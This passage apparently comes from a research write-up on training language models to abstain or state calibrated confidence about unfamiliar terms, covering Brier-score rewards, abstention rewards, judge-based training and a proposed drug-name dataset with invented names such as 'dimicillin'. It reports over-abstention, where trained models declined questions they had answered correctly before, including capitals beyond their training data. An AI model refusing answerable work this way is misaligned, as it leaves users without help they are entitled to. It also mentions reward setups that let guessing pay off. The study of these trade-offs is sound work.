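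*DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests models that can use both retrieved documents and memory, reports a more extreme case. After abstention training with Trust-Align, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Before the training, the model had correctly answered 43% of the questions it now declined. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, while this benchmark also accepts answers from memory. The other two abstention-trained models in the test also abstained more and attempted fewer answers.

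### Rewarding calibrated percentages

Reinforcement learning can adjust a model's confidence more finely than a "sure" or "unsure" label can. For reasoning models, it usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores the same as admitting that a term is unknown. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), the benchmark AbstentionBench showed that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse.

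Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence with each answer and rewarded it by

$$R=y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

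Suppose a model gives a dose for tiopronin and has a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating 30% gives the highest average reward. In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the best stated confidence is $p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

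The Brier score alone would not have this second property, because a model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Adding $y$ removes that incentive, but it doesn't work for the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, because that rule's penalties have no upper limit. Even with $y$ added to the logarithmic score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would average −0.31, while the absurd answer would still get 0.

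The group trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions with supporting passages, some of which had been removed. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other datasets, its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the untrained base model. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 respectively.

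The skill therefore partly transfers, although an error of 0.21 is still large. The test sets include obscure facts, science and maths, but none tests rare vocabulary.

This training does not teach the model to refuse. An answer with accurately stated confidence earns $p^2$, which is never less than the 0 for a wrong answer at 0% confidence, so the model always does at least as well by giving its best guess. Asked about dimicillin, it might say that the drug treats chest infections and add "confidence 5%". A separate program would have to withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the reward suits this arrangement, because it equals twice the score the program would earn under penalty scoring, averaged over every possible threshold. The number of correct answers withheld depends on the threshold,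 and at an AUROC of 0.68 a strict one would withhold many.

The method can also leave a model's stated confidence almost unchanged. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a similar reward. In the longest run, the model's stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied from 0.69 to 0.81, though the runs were only lightly tuned. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason, which is that the model can learn only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it almost always writes 90%, the reward rarely has a lower number to favour.

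*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* instead fine-tuned the model to state a confidence derived from its own activations. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 on the kind of questions used in training. This method is one way to make replies depend on the recognition signals that probes find inside models.

### Rewarding abstention directly

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" by giving that reply a reward between those for right and wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

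When no answer key exists, developers often reward a model based on another language model's judgment of its answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that this can teach a model to decline questions it could previously answer. After 120 training steps with a Qwen model as judge, Llama-3.1-8B stopped naming the capitals of some former states. Before training, it had named them correctly in all 32 attempts. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, yet the model also refused to name capitals that those 17 didn't cover. A judge that knows little about old antibiotics could presumably teach a model to decline questions about all of them.

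The same work found that training made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected, and the judge's knowledge explained only about one in a hundred of the corrections. The researchers therefore replaced the judge with the model's own answers from before training. They rewarded the model for giving the answer most of these samples agreed on, and for abstaining where they disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. The model also still named nine in ten of the capitals that training with a strict judge made it refuse to name.

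However, a reward based on self-agreement can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If a model calls dimicillin a penicillin in all ten samples, the reward will reinforce that answer.

Training a separate component may work better than changing the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared the two approaches on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

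The selector, a small trained program that decides which of the model's answers to release, released answers to 31% of trivia questions, compared with 20% for a simple confidence filter. Of the released answers, 15% were wrong, compared with 23% for the filter. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. On a second set of factual questions, the selector beat the filter but scored worse than declining every question, so neither approach transferred reliably even between two sets of general-knowledge questions.

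### A training set for obscure terms

In their written standards, developers already ask models in general terms to express uncertainty. OpenAI's first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* treats calibration as part of honesty, according to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, but Anthropic warns in the document that training may not always produce the behaviour it describes.

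A developer could combine the methods above into a training set for drug names. The design below is a proposal, not a tested method.

The developer would start with about 3,000 official drug names, divided as evenly as possible into six bands by how often they appear in the training text, from never to more than 100,000 times. Each band would include names with and without a standard affix.

The next step is to measure what the model knows about each name. Asking three questions per name (its class, its use and how it works) and sampling ten answers to each question gives 90,000 answers. Gekhman and colleagues used 170 answers per question, which would bring the total to about 1.5 million.

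To tell whether the model remembers a name or infers its meaning from the ending, the developer would also ask about an invented counterpart for each real name that has an affix. The counterpart would keep the ending and change the rest, so ampicillin might become dimicillin. If the model gives an answer only for the real name, that answer probably comes from memory.

The set would include about 1,000 more invented drug names, in questions worded exactly like those about real drugs. The target answers would then depend on what the model has shown it knows, not on whether the drug exists.

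| What the measurements show | Example | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model reliably recalls the fact | amoxicillin | The fact, without a hedge |
| It recalls the drug but not this fact | tiopronin, asked how it works | "Tiopronin prevents kidney stones in cystinuria. I'm not sure how it works." |
| It can infer only the class | dimicillin, or a real penicillin it has not learned | "The ending suggests an antibiotic, but I do not recognise this name." |
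| It has neither memory nor a clue | dimiglimto, or a real drug it has not learned | "I do not recognise this name." |

The third target keeps the useful part of a guess. Srinivas and colleagues similarly argue that, for unknown names, a more general statement is almost always true where a specific one may not be. No target contains a claim that a drug does not exist or a fact that the model lacked. Training on the set should therefore avoid teaching the model to guess and prevent most of the interference between similar names.

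If the model recalls a fact only some of the time, relabeling it as unknown could remove a useful training example. Gekhman and colleagues got their best accuracy, 43.6%, by fine-tuning on such facts with their correct answers, compared with 40.5% when they used only the best-known facts. The developer could instead keep the correct answer and add a hedge about that fact.

The main risk is that the model learns to spot invented names by their style. If a program always builds them the same way, the model could learn to say "I do not recognise this name" in response to that pattern, and still invent uses for real drugs it has never encountered. Unknown real names with the same targets make this shortcut less useful. The developer could also build the training names by joining pieces of real words, and the test names by another method. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language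 Models* (2026), for example, generates names from the letter pairs of real ones. The strictest test would again use drugs that received their names after the training text ended.

The opposite error is refusing to answer questions about rare drugs that the model does know. To detect it, the developer would keep some known names from every frequency band out of the training data and compare refusals on them before and after training. The comparison should also cover each drug class separately, because an average over all names could hide the loss of a whole group, as with the capitals of former states.

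Careless additions to the set could undo its effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents written confidently about things that do not exist. The gap between the probabilities it gave that real things and invented things were real shrank from 0.94 to 0.62. The probability for real things hardly changed, so the model had become more likely to accept invented things as real. Adding product descriptions or patient stories that use the invented drug names could have the same effect.

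The labels would also go out of date, because they apply to only one version of the model. A new version may correctly describe drugs that the old one could not, so reusing the set would train it to call those drugs unknown. The developer would have to repeat the measurements for each new base model.

Finally, a model might learn the sentence about endings only as a formula for drug names. Eponyms and catalogue codes should stay out of the training set so they can be used to test transfer. Casper-Lew Syndrome has no informative ending, and a model that replied "The ending suggests a syndrome" would have learned the wording without learning when to use it.
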